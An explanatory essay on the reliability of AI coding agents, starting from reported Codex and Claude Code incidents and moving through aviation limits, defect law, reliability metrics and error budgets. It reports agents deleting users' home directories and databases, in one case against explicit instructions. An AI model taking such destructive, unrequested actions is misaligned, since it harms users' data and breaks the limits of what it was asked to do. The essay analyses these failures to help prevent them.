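Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes Sottiaux as saying that the deletions happened "extremely rarely", but also that this was "not how we want the system to behave", even in full access without safeguards. He said OpenAI would update the model's instructions, guide more users towards safer permission settings and add safeguards to the harness. He also promised a detailed post-mortem within days.

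Accounts of the completed repair appeared in August. According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Decoder, Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it, and OpenAI has removed a way for users to turn on full access by accident. An unsigned summary, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, stronger automatic checks on risky deletions, and further safety training. OpenAI thus went back to giving the model cautionary instructions, at least on this point. It is uncertain whether the older instructions would have prevented the deletions.

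Neither account gives a failure rate, and Sottiaux did not give one in July, so the frequency of the deletions is unknown. Public complaints do not rule out the deletions being extremely rare, because with enough sessions even a one-in-a-million failure will produce some. One Slashdot commenter argued that they do, because most of those affected would stay silent or be bound by confidentiality agreements.

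The rate would also depend on which sessions OpenAI counted. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten deletions occurred in 10 million sessions, all of them among the 5% that ran with full access and no protection. The overall rate would be one in a million, but the rate among the sessions at risk would be one in 50,000. A developer who ran 1,000 such sessions would have about a 2% chance of losing files.

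### Whether a warned user's loss is the maker's defect

Vaughan argues that the sandbox was never optional. Every deletion reported in July occurred in full access mode, with no sandbox and no requests for approval. A Slashdot commenter added that Codex has full access turned off and auto review turned on by default, so users must have removed the protections themselves. On this view, developers who turn off the protections accept the risk of the deletions they were meant to prevent.

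Users could also have limited the damage easily. A backup protects against a failing disk or a stolen laptop as well as an agent's mistakes. The Slashdot commenter starts every agent task with a fresh copy of the working files and gives the agent no permission to change the originals. TechRadar reports that when the Claude Code agent deleted 48,218 files, most people who replied on Reddit blamed the developer for keeping no copy elsewhere. Some developers also need an unrestricted mode, for instance to let an agent set up a whole machine. If the maker had to guarantee that nothing could go wrong in that mode, it might have to withdraw the mode.

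The argument for calling the deletions a defect is that Shumer gave the agent the power to delete his home directory but did not ask it to. Another Slashdot commenter observed that ordinary desktop programs have long had full access to the user's home folder. If a text editor erased that folder while clearing its temporary files, we would not excuse the editor just because the user had let it run. Full access explains why the mistake did so much damage, but the agent would have chosen the wrong target in any access mode.

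Users also may not have chosen the risk freely. In the Windows thread, a user who reported losing about 240 GB had turned on full access because the sandboxed agent could not create files without running Python scripts. Many users will leave a safe mode that gets in the way of ordinary work, and the maker can predict that. The August repair suggests that some users had entered full access by accident, and a warning does little to protect people who don't know they have switched the mode on.

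Careful instructions did not prevent data loss either. The developer in the TechRadar case had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The agent was clearing a test folder that contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to files stored elsewhere. It followed the junctions and deleted the original files.

A warning can reasonably affect who pays for the loss. Someone who turns off two protections and keeps no backup has a weaker claim than someone who lost files in the default mode. But the warning has little bearing on whether the maker should repair the fault. It may keep some people out of the mode, but the fault is just as severe for everyone who still uses it. Here OpenAI could prevent a large loss by checking a deletion command's target, without taking full access away from anyone who wanted it. By making that repair, OpenAI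 treated the deletions as a defect, whatever it thought of the users' settings.

The argument about consent is stronger when the risk can't be separated from what the user wants. If a developer tells an agent to remove every file that looks unused, the agent will sometimes remove a file that someone needed, and no check can detect every user's intentions. A maker could accept some of those losses as long as users can restore the files.

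### How aviation sets its limit

Other industries have had to set limits on rare, severe failures for much longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), explains how makers of large aircraft can meet the agency's safety rules. It ties the permitted probability of each failure to the severity of its effect.

| Effect of the failure | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
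|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

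The billion comes from a simple calculation. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. This gave one such accident per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally:

(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000

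A maker of AI tools can use the same method with its own figures. Suppose it will accept one permanent loss of user data per million sessions and can list 20 ways an agent could cause one. The limit for each way is then one loss per 20 million sessions. To confirm by testing that just one of them is within its limit, the maker would need 60 million sessions without a failure.

Aircraft engineers can't run tests for a billion hours either, so they calculate how failures combine. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Similarly, if an agent issued a dangerous deletion in one session in 10,000 and an automatic check missed one in 1,000 of those deletions, a deletion would get through in one session in 10 million. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the check does not tend to miss the same cases the agent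 gets wrong. If the check is a second copy of the same model, it may well misread the same variable. In Shumer's case, the agent that reportedly ran the destructive command was itself a reviewer.

The aviation rules also forbid any design in which a single failure, however unlikely, can be catastrophic. This may be the most useful principle for AI tools, because a maker can apply it without knowing how often the failure happens. With full access and no sandbox or auto review, a single wrong command could destroy a home directory, and anyone could have seen that from the design before the first deletion.

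Aviation's numbers transfer badly to AI tools. An hour of flight is a fairly uniform unit, but a session can last a minute or a day, and most sessions delete nothing. For this failure, a rate per deletion command might be more informative. Engineers also have long records of how valves and sensors fail, whereas a model can misuse any command it can run. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires more rigorous development and testing as the possible consequences get worse, and aviation does not assign that software a failure probability. The limit of one in a billion exists to prevent hundreds of deaths at once, so it would be hard to justify for the loss of files, though not for an agent that controlled industrial equipment.

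### Vehicle defects

US vehicle law sets no fixed number of failures that makes a part defective. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court considered wheels that had broken on pickup trucks. General Motors blamed owners for overloading the trucks, often with heavy campers. The court held that a part is defective if it is subject to a "significant number of failures" in normal operation, and that "significant" means only more than a trivial number. The court said to consider the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and the part's importance to the vehicle's safe operation.

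Severity therefore lowers the number of failures needed to establish a defect. A few broken steering columns may be enough where the same number of broken radios would not. The court's approach suits AI tools better than a fixed limit, because a maker can apply it before knowing the precise failure rate. The comparison with similar parts is harder for AI tools, since makers of coding agents do not routinely publish how often their tools delete files.

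The court also counted failures caused by an owner's misuse of the vehicle, if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. A maker that offers a full access mode can foresee that some users who find the sandbox obstructive will run the agent without protection. By analogy, the deletions would count towards a significant number of failures even if those users had been careless. The analogy has limits, because the statute concerns accidents and injuries on the road, and because a car, unlike an agent, cannot ask its owner to confirm each action.

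The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which enforces this law, addressed software in a 2016 guidance bulletin on automated vehicles. It took the view that once engineers know the root cause of a hazard, a defect can exist before any vehicle has failed on the road. By the same reasoning, an AI tool's maker who finds the `$HOME` mistake in testing could call it a defect before any user has lost anything.

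### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's product liability directive (2024/2853) expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the version of GPT-5.6 released in July.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider how the maker presented the product, what instructions came with it and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. The directive sets no minimum failure rate. A warning counts as part of the presentation, but under the directive's recitals, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The maker can't exclude its liability by contract. A court may reduce the compensation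 if the user's fault contributed to the damage, so the maker could still point to missing backups.

The Court of Justice of the European Union showed how severity affects these expectations in a 2015 ruling under the previous directive. The case concerned pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from groups with an abnormally high risk of failure. The court held that every device in such a group could count as defective, even if nobody had shown a fault in it. Patients were entitled to especially high safety because a failure could kill them.

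The new directive also covers destroyed or corrupted data, but not data used for professional purposes. Someone who loses family photographs might therefore have a claim, while a company that loses its production database would have to rely on its contract or national law. If the user can restore the data from a backup at no cost, there may be no loss to compensate. Many of the worst things a coding agent can do would fall outside the directive, so a maker that used it as its only test for a defect would leave serious failures unrepaired.

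Incident registers use a looser test than any of these laws. An automatically generated entry in the OECD's monitor, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, classified the Codex deletions as an AI incident because the harm had occurred. This is a sensible way to collect cases, but it doesn't help a maker decide which to address first.

### A severity scale

A maker can turn these ideas into a scale that sets a rule for action at each level of severity. The scale below is illustrative, and its one numerical threshold is invented. Engineers would rate each failure by the worst result it could plausibly cause, not by what happened to one user. Guillemot recovered most of his files, but the next user might not, so his case belongs with the permanent losses. Warning users does not lower a failure's level.

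| Level | What one occurrence does | Rule for action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nuisance | Costs the user a few minutes, and asking again usually solves the problem | Repair it if the total time saved is worth more than the repair |
| 2. Recoverable loss | Costs the user hours, but they can restore the earlier state | Investigate if the rate rises above its baseline or exceeds one session in 10,000 |
| 3. Permanent loss | Destroys data that the user may be unable to recover | Investigate after one confirmed report, and add a safeguard before the cause is known |
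| 4. Harm beyond the user's own data | Injures someone, or destroys or exposes data that other people depend on | After one credible case, in testing or in use, suspend the feature until no single mistake can cause the harm |

The rules for the upper levels apply after a single case, because a maker would usually need too many sessions to measure a failure rate. As a result, engineers will sometimes investigate a report that turns out to be mistaken. In November 2026, a user named lasertiger claimed in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that Codex, running a later model, had caused more than $10,000 of damage. Under these rules, OpenAI would first have to establish whether the claim was credible, which it could do from the session's log of commands.

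On this scale, the language switching in Codex is a nuisance, the loss of Shumer's files is permanent, and the loss of Lemos's production database reaches the highest level if customers depended on it. In that case, OpenAI would have had to suspend unprotected full access in mid-July, about five weeks before Renascence reported the repair. The suspension would have interrupted every developer who used the mode safely, and their lost time should be counted too. A maker could reduce this disruption by suspending only the dangerous part, for example by requiring approval for deletions outside the project folder and for commands that erase a database.

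## Measuring an agent's reliability over whole tasks

A maker can write a rule about deleted files because people can agree on whether a file is gone. Most failed sessions are harder to describe. An agent misreads a setting or edits the wrong function, and the developer doesn't get what they asked for. To judge such failures, a maker needs to know how often the agent completes a whole task and whether it would complete the same task again.

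### From steps to tasks

The formula for independent steps also gives an agent's chance of finishing a task without an error, which is s^n for n steps that each succeed with probability s. At 99% per step, the agent has only even odds of finishing 69 steps. To work backwards from a target for the whole task, take the nth root:

required success per step = target^(1/n)

To finish a 100-step task 95% of the time, an agent needs a success rate of 0.95^(1/100), or about 99.95%, on each step. An agent that fails on 1% of steps would need to cut its error rate by a factor of about 20.

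| Success per step | Steps at which the odds are even | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 74% |
| 99.95% | 1,386 | 95% | 86% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% | 97% |

Agents recover from many of the errors that the formula treats as fatal. Suppose an agent makes errors in 1% of steps and recovers from nine in ten of them (invented figures). Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing without one falls to 50% at about 693 steps instead of 69. But an agent has to notice an error to recover from it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer service agents that look up and change orders through a set of tools. If such an agent enters the number of the wrong order, the tool may accept it because the number is real, and the agent then gets no sign of the mistake.

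Some steps also matter more than others. In the benchmark's online shop, 7 of the 15 tools can change the database. A wrong lookup does no damage unless the agent acts on it. Yao and colleagues found that tasks requiring more changes to the database were harder.

They also examined 36 failures by GPT-4o, the best model they tested. In 55% of them, the agent gave a tool or the customer wrong information, and in 25% it chose the wrong kind of action. In 19%, it completed only part of the request. For example, when a customer wanted to correct the address on all their orders, the agent stopped after checking one. An agent can fail this way even if every step it takes is correct, so a per-step success rate won't reveal the problem.

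Errors also cluster in difficult sessions. In another invented example, steps fail 1% of the time on average, but the rate is 0.1% in nine sessions out of ten and about 9% in the tenth. If every step had the same 1% risk, 37% of 100-step sessions would finish without an error. With the clustering, 81% would, because most errors occur in sessions that already contain one.

The formula is still useful for showing how demanding a long task is. But to find out how often an agent finishes, its maker has to run it on whole tasks and count how many it completes.

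### Succeeding every time

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's written policy. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with only one correct final state of the database. The simulated customer words its messages differently from run to run, so the agent must reach the same final state through a different conversation each time.

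Yao and colleagues introduced **pass^k**, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts, averaged over the tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k makes sense for code when automated tests can pick out the attempt that works. A customer service agent usually has one chance with each customer, so its failures matter even if it would have succeeded on another try.

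To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average when there are few runs.

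GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. The model is now old, but researchers still use the measure. *CAST* (2026), for example, reports it on τ-bench and on an extension with more varied customers.

If GPT-4o's chance of success had been 61% on each task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. The measured value was more than ten times higher because some tasks were harder than others. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task at least 40 times with another model, GPT-4 Turbo, and found that success rates varied widely between tasks. Tasks that the agent nearly always completes keep pass^k high even over many attempts.

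The table shows three invented agents that each succeed in 90% of attempts overall.

| How the agent reaches 90% | pass^8 |
|---|---|
| It succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 43% |
| It always succeeds on 80% of tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest | 80% |
| It always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest | 90% |

A user of the agent in the top row can't fully rely on it for any task. Trying again helps if the user can tell that the first attempt failed, because two attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. If nobody checks the work, one job in ten goes wrong and the user can't predict which. Princeton's *Key Findings* similarly accepts moderate reliability in a coding assistant whose output people review, but not in an agent that manages a database by itself.

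Retrying doesn't help with the agent in the bottom row, but its users can learn which tasks to do themselves. Its failures are also easier to investigate, because an engineer can reproduce them at will. The engineer may still be unable to fix a failure for now if the task is too hard for the model.

Because pass^k describes repetitions of the same task, it suits a company whose agent handles the same kind of refund for thousands of customers. If a developer instead gives any of the three agents eight different tasks chosen at random, the chance that all eight succeed is 43%, since each task has a 90% chance of success on average.

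Real agents fall between these extremes. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. But METR normally runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would succeed in all six 53% of the time. GPT-5 may therefore occasionally fail at some of the tasks it always completed in METR's tests.

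### The Princeton reliability study

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents, because people disagree about what counts as a failure and nobody can list the situations an agent will meet. The Princeton University researchers drew four dimensions of reliability from the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess their systems. They measure these dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

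| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory (distribution) | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Trajectory (sequence) | Whether the runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resource | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Fault | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools time out or return errors |
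| | Environment | How much it keeps when data formats and tool parameters change |
| | Prompt | How much it keeps when the wording of the instructions changes |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether an agent that is 80% confident succeeds 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident about its successes than its failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
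| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rules |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The metric closest to pass^k is outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, because the score measures only consistency. It scores 0.36 if four runs succeed and 0.04 if three do. Over many runs, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would score 0.64, and one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest would score 1. With only five runs per task, chance raises the average score somewhat. An agent that succeeds half the time on a task would average about 0.2 on it instead of 0.

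For each kind of robustness, the researchers divide the accuracy under the changed conditions by the normal accuracy, and cap the result at 1. The Brier score compares the agent's stated confidence c, between 0 and 1, with the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 on a task if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

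The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, trajectories and resources, and the robustness score gives equal weight to its three metrics. Predictability uses the Brier score alone.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, run code and read files. The airline part of τ-bench was cut from 50 tasks to 26 because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

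Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each instruction five times, simulated faults in 20% of tool calls, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its answer.

#### What the researchers found

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The table shows six of the 15 agents in the GAIA results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page.

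| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 68.5% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 34.4% | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 12.9% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The most accurate agent got six times as many answers right as the least accurate one, but their reliability scores were closer, at 0.84 and 0.69. The two had the same outcome consistency, the first because it usually succeeded and the second because it usually failed. An agent could score 0.84 if a quarter of its tasks succeeded in four runs out of five and the rest had the same result every time.

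The most accurate agent was also the worst of the 15 at discrimination. Given one task it had solved and one it had failed, its confidence score was higher for the solved one only 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Its scores would give users little warning about which answers to check. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but a model's average confidence can match its overall success rate even if its scores don't separate the tasks it will solve from those it will fail.

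Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may search for something else. Agents also varied the order of their actions more than the kinds of action they used. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

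#### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score depends on how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

The severity weights are 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. In an invented example, an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and commits a high-severity violation, such as deleting a customer's data, in 1% of tasks. Because these violations are rare, its safety score is 0.99, and including safety in the average would raise its overall reliability from 0.80 to about 0.85.

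Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint. On GAIA, every agent's safety score was 0.99 or 1.00, so the average would hardly have distinguished between them anyway. On τ-bench, newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

#### Objections to the study

Accuracy and reliability scores are hard to compare. An agent that got only 12.9% of GAIA answers right already had a reliability score of 0.69, which left little room for improvement. Two of the robustness metrics were close to 1 for most agents, so they could hardly rise. Some of the gap between the accuracy and reliability trends therefore comes from how the researchers built the reliability score. The most accurate agent's poor discrimination score is stronger evidence that reliability can lag behind accuracy, because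 that score had plenty of room to rise.

The equal weights are also debatable. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, the same share as consistency in the route to the answer. A developer may not care which files an agent reads first if the bug gets fixed. The Brier score makes up a third, although many users never see an agent's confidence. The researchers acknowledge that the weights are subjective and suggest changing them to suit the use. A maker that wants to know whether its tool is failing people would learn more from the separate metrics than from the total.

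Another objection is that a separate measure is unnecessary, because a perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The GAIA results partly support the objection. All four agents with accuracy above 65% had an outcome consistency of 0.83 or 0.84, while none of those between 30% and 65% scored above 0.76. Consistency may therefore improve by itself as agents approach perfect accuracy, but until then people still have to use less consistent agents.

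The choice of benchmarks limits the study more than the formulas do. With only 26 airline tasks, a single task changes the accuracy by almost four percentage points. GPT-4o judged the safety violations, and its judgments can be wrong. The study used one harness for each benchmark and did not test Claude Code or Codex, though tests of both are planned. Running the models at temperature zero may have made them look more consistent than they would be at their usual settings.

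In AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers described the findings of an earlier version, which covered 14 models, as tentative. The current version covers 15 models and corrects an error in the earlier description of how outcome consistency is calculated. The overall conclusion is much the same.

### What a stricter success rate does to task length

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from that time. The **time horizon** is the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the agent should succeed on about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent usually needs less time than the expert.

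In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its 80% horizon was a little over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a second-hand account that cites the academic Ethan Mollick. Lowering the acceptable failure rate from one in two to one in five therefore cut the horizon to about a fifth or less.

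Even an 80% success rate is far below what people expect of most software. METR doesn't report a horizon for 99%, and the available figures are too few to calculate one. The table shows three attempts. The middle column assumes the agent has the same risk of failure in every hour of a task, which is the step formula with hours in place of steps. The other two assume an S-shaped logistic curve on a logarithmic scale of task length, with an 80% horizon of three hours. They differ only in the 50% horizon, which could well be longer than 16 hours.

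| Success rate | Logistic curve, 50% at 16 hours | Constant risk per hour, 50% at 16 hours | Logistic curve, 50% at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 24 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | about 5 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | about 14 minutes | about 1.5 minutes |

The 99% values differ by a factor of more than nine, and none of them was measured. The constant-risk model also predicts an 80% horizon well above the reported three hours, possibly because some short tasks are hard for reasons other than their length.

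A direct measurement would need many more tasks. METR's set has over a hundred, but many of them would be too long, since an agent may reach 99% only on tasks that take a person a few minutes. METR explains that such short tasks are harder to design and that reliable human times for them are harder to get. Broken tasks would also distort the result, since even a perfect agent can't score above 99% if 1% of the tasks have a wrong answer key. In the airline part of τ-bench, nearly half of the tasks had errors.

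The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. Growth at the same rate would not close the gap between the horizons. If the 99% horizon is four minutes and the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the 99% horizon would have to double eight times to reach the present 50% horizon.

The best agents' time horizons are also becoming difficult to measure. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The newest entry in its update log is Mythos Preview, and the log has no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Measuring longer horizons will require longer tasks, each of which takes a human expert days to complete.

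METR's results also don't translate directly into a failure rate for a coding product. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas a developer's request often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten habits. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. But a product's users may mostly ask for short, routine changes, on which the agent would do better than its horizon suggests.

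A maker that wants to know whether its agent succeeds 99% of the time on such changes needs to test it on at least 300 different tasks of that kind, even if the agent completes all of them. The maker should also investigate each failure before counting it, because at a 99% success rate a few faulty tasks could account for all the failures.

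## Setting the target and the error budget

Once a maker can measure how often its tool succeeds, it has to decide what success rate is good enough. Companies that run large websites have long faced the same decision about outages, and many use a procedure that Google's engineers developed. They set a target, calculate how many failures it permits, and decide in advance what they will do if there are more.

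### Google's procedure

Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter in a workbook for engineers who keep services running, describes the procedure. It has four main steps.

1. Choose a measure that users care about and express it as good events divided by total events, such as the share of requests that get a successful response.
2. Set a **service level objective (SLO)**, which is a target for that measure over a stated period.
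3. Subtract the objective from 100% to get the **error budget**, the amount of failure that the objective allows.
4. Agree in writing what will happen when the budget runs out, and who will do it.

An objective of 99.9% leaves an error budget of 0.1%. For a coding agent with a million sessions a day, that allows 1,000 failed sessions a day, or 30,000 in 30 days. A bad update that causes 15,000 failures in one afternoon uses half of the 30-day budget.

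Google advises against an objective of 100%. Each extra nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, is harder to achieve, and users notice it less because their own devices and internet connections also fail. Changes to a service are the main cause of outages, so a team that was allowed no failures could never improve its product.

The fourth step ties the objective to what the team does. Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) is written for an imaginary online game. If failures over the previous four weeks exceed the budget, the team stops all releases except urgent fixes and security patches. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team has to write a review and commit to at least one top-priority action to address the cause. But Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features while releases are stopped, the changes pile up and some will almost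 inevitably break when the team releases them.

Discussing this policy also tests the objective. If the product manager thinks many users would have a bad experience before anyone had to act, the objective is too loose. If the developers think they could hardly ever release a feature, they can argue for a looser one.

An error budget does not reflect how failures are spread over time. Google's engineers think a four-hour outage once a month would probably upset fewer users than a constant failure rate of 0.5%, although the two use about the same budget. Many rare failures of AI tools occur at a constant rate.

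### How quickly the budget is running out

If a maker waits until the budget is gone, it acts too late. Engineers therefore watch the **burn rate**, which is how fast failures are using up the budget:

burn rate = current failure rate / failure rate that the objective allows

A 30-day budget lasts 30 days at a burn rate of 1 and three days at a burn rate of 10. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends alerting an engineer when failures use a certain share of the budget within a certain window. The burn rate for the alert is that share times the length of the budget period, divided by the length of the window. Using 2% of a 30-day (720-hour) budget in one hour is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4, which Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* also lists as a threshold.

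The table applies Google's three suggested alerts to the agent with a million sessions a day and a 99.9% objective, assuming sessions are spread evenly over the day.

| Budget used | Burn rate | Failure rate | Failed sessions | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | 600 | Call an engineer at once |
| 5% in 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | 1,500 | Call an engineer at once |
| 10% in 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | 3,000 | Open a ticket for the next working day |

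Google also recommends checking a second window, one-twelfth as long as the first, so that the alert stops soon after the problem does. Otherwise the one-hour alert could continue for most of an hour after engineers fixed the fault.

Anthropic's misrouting bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. With a 99.9% objective, that is a burn rate of 8, which would trigger the six-hour alert in under five hours. But the misrouted requests still got answers, so an alert based only on error messages would have counted them as successes.

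### When a successful response is wrong

A web server reports its own failures with a status code in the 500s, but an agent that edits the wrong function normally returns the code for success. In an example from tianpan.co's *SLOs for Non-Deterministic Systems*, an AI feature responds in 180 milliseconds, in the correct format, with a made-up legal citation.

To count such failures, the maker needs a way to judge answers. For data-processing systems, Google suggests either feeding in cases with known answers or sampling real outputs and working out the right answers by a separate method, which usually takes more resources. For an AI tool, a fixed test set can supply the known answers, but it has to keep resembling real use. To check real outputs, makers often use another language model as a grader, and its false alarms count against the error budget along with the real failures. Pan, in *SLOs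 for Non-Deterministic AI Features*, recommends comparing the grader with people before relying on it and reviewing a sample of its grades every week.

Pan would run checks that take little compute, such as whether an answer contains the required fields, on all traffic and use the model grader on 5% to 10% of it. For the agent with a million sessions a day, even 5% is 50,000 sessions. That is more than the maker needs to measure a common failure, since 1,000 random sessions are enough to measure an 85% success rate to within about two percentage points. But if a failure occurs once in 10,000 sessions, the daily sample of 50,000 will contain only about five cases.

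Engineers at Honeycomb, a monitoring software company, could not write the usual tests to check whether a change had broken Query Assistant, a feature built on a language model. They set objectives on data from live use instead.

Another measure is how often people overrule the agent. Devineni, in *SLO Design for Agentic AI Systems*, sets a target of no more than 8% of decisions overruled in any 24 hours. This rate can fall because the agent has improved or because people have stopped checking its work. Devineni also excludes time spent consulting a person from the agent's speed targets, since the agent could otherwise score better on speed by acting without asking.

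An objective of 99.9% would put some AI products permanently over budget because their success rates start much lower. The tianpan.co article describes systems that begin at around 85%. Fin, Intercom's customer service agent, resolved 51% of conversations without customisation, according to Anthropic, whose models it uses.

With an 85% objective, however, the usual alerts hardly work. The budget is 15%, so even if every session failed, the burn rate would be only 6.7. The one-hour alert could never go off, and the six-hour alert would need 90% of sessions to fail. If the success rate fell to 70%, many users would notice, but the burn rate would be just 2. The maker therefore also needs an alert for changes from the baseline.

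Devineni insists on measuring real traffic, including some tool failures, for at least 30 days before setting any objective. He warns that teams that commit to 99.5% after a week of demonstrations use up their error budget in the first real incident. The tianpan.co article suggests updating the baseline continuously from the last 7 or 30 days, but this can hide a slow decline. In one of Pan's examples, the share of good answers falls from 91% to 83% over three weeks. If the decline is steady, the average of the previous seven days is never more than about 1.5 points above the current level. A fixed baseline from before the decline would show the full eight-point drop.

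Practitioners also keep separate budgets for different types of failure. The tianpan.co article allows 5% of answers to be factually wrong and 1% to have an invalid format. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sets budgets by use, so two products built on the same model can have different limits. It allows customer-facing products, such as service chatbots, five failures per 1,000 requests, weighted by importance.

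A single budget for common and rare failures would hide changes in the rare ones. Suppose 150,000 sessions a day end in a wrong answer and 3,000 stall. If stalls double, total failures rise by only 2%.

Stopping releases may also do little good if the failures come from harder tasks or from another company's model. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes that the maker instead let the agent do more by itself while plenty of the error budget remains, and send more of its decisions to people as the budget runs down.

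### Four ways to choose the number

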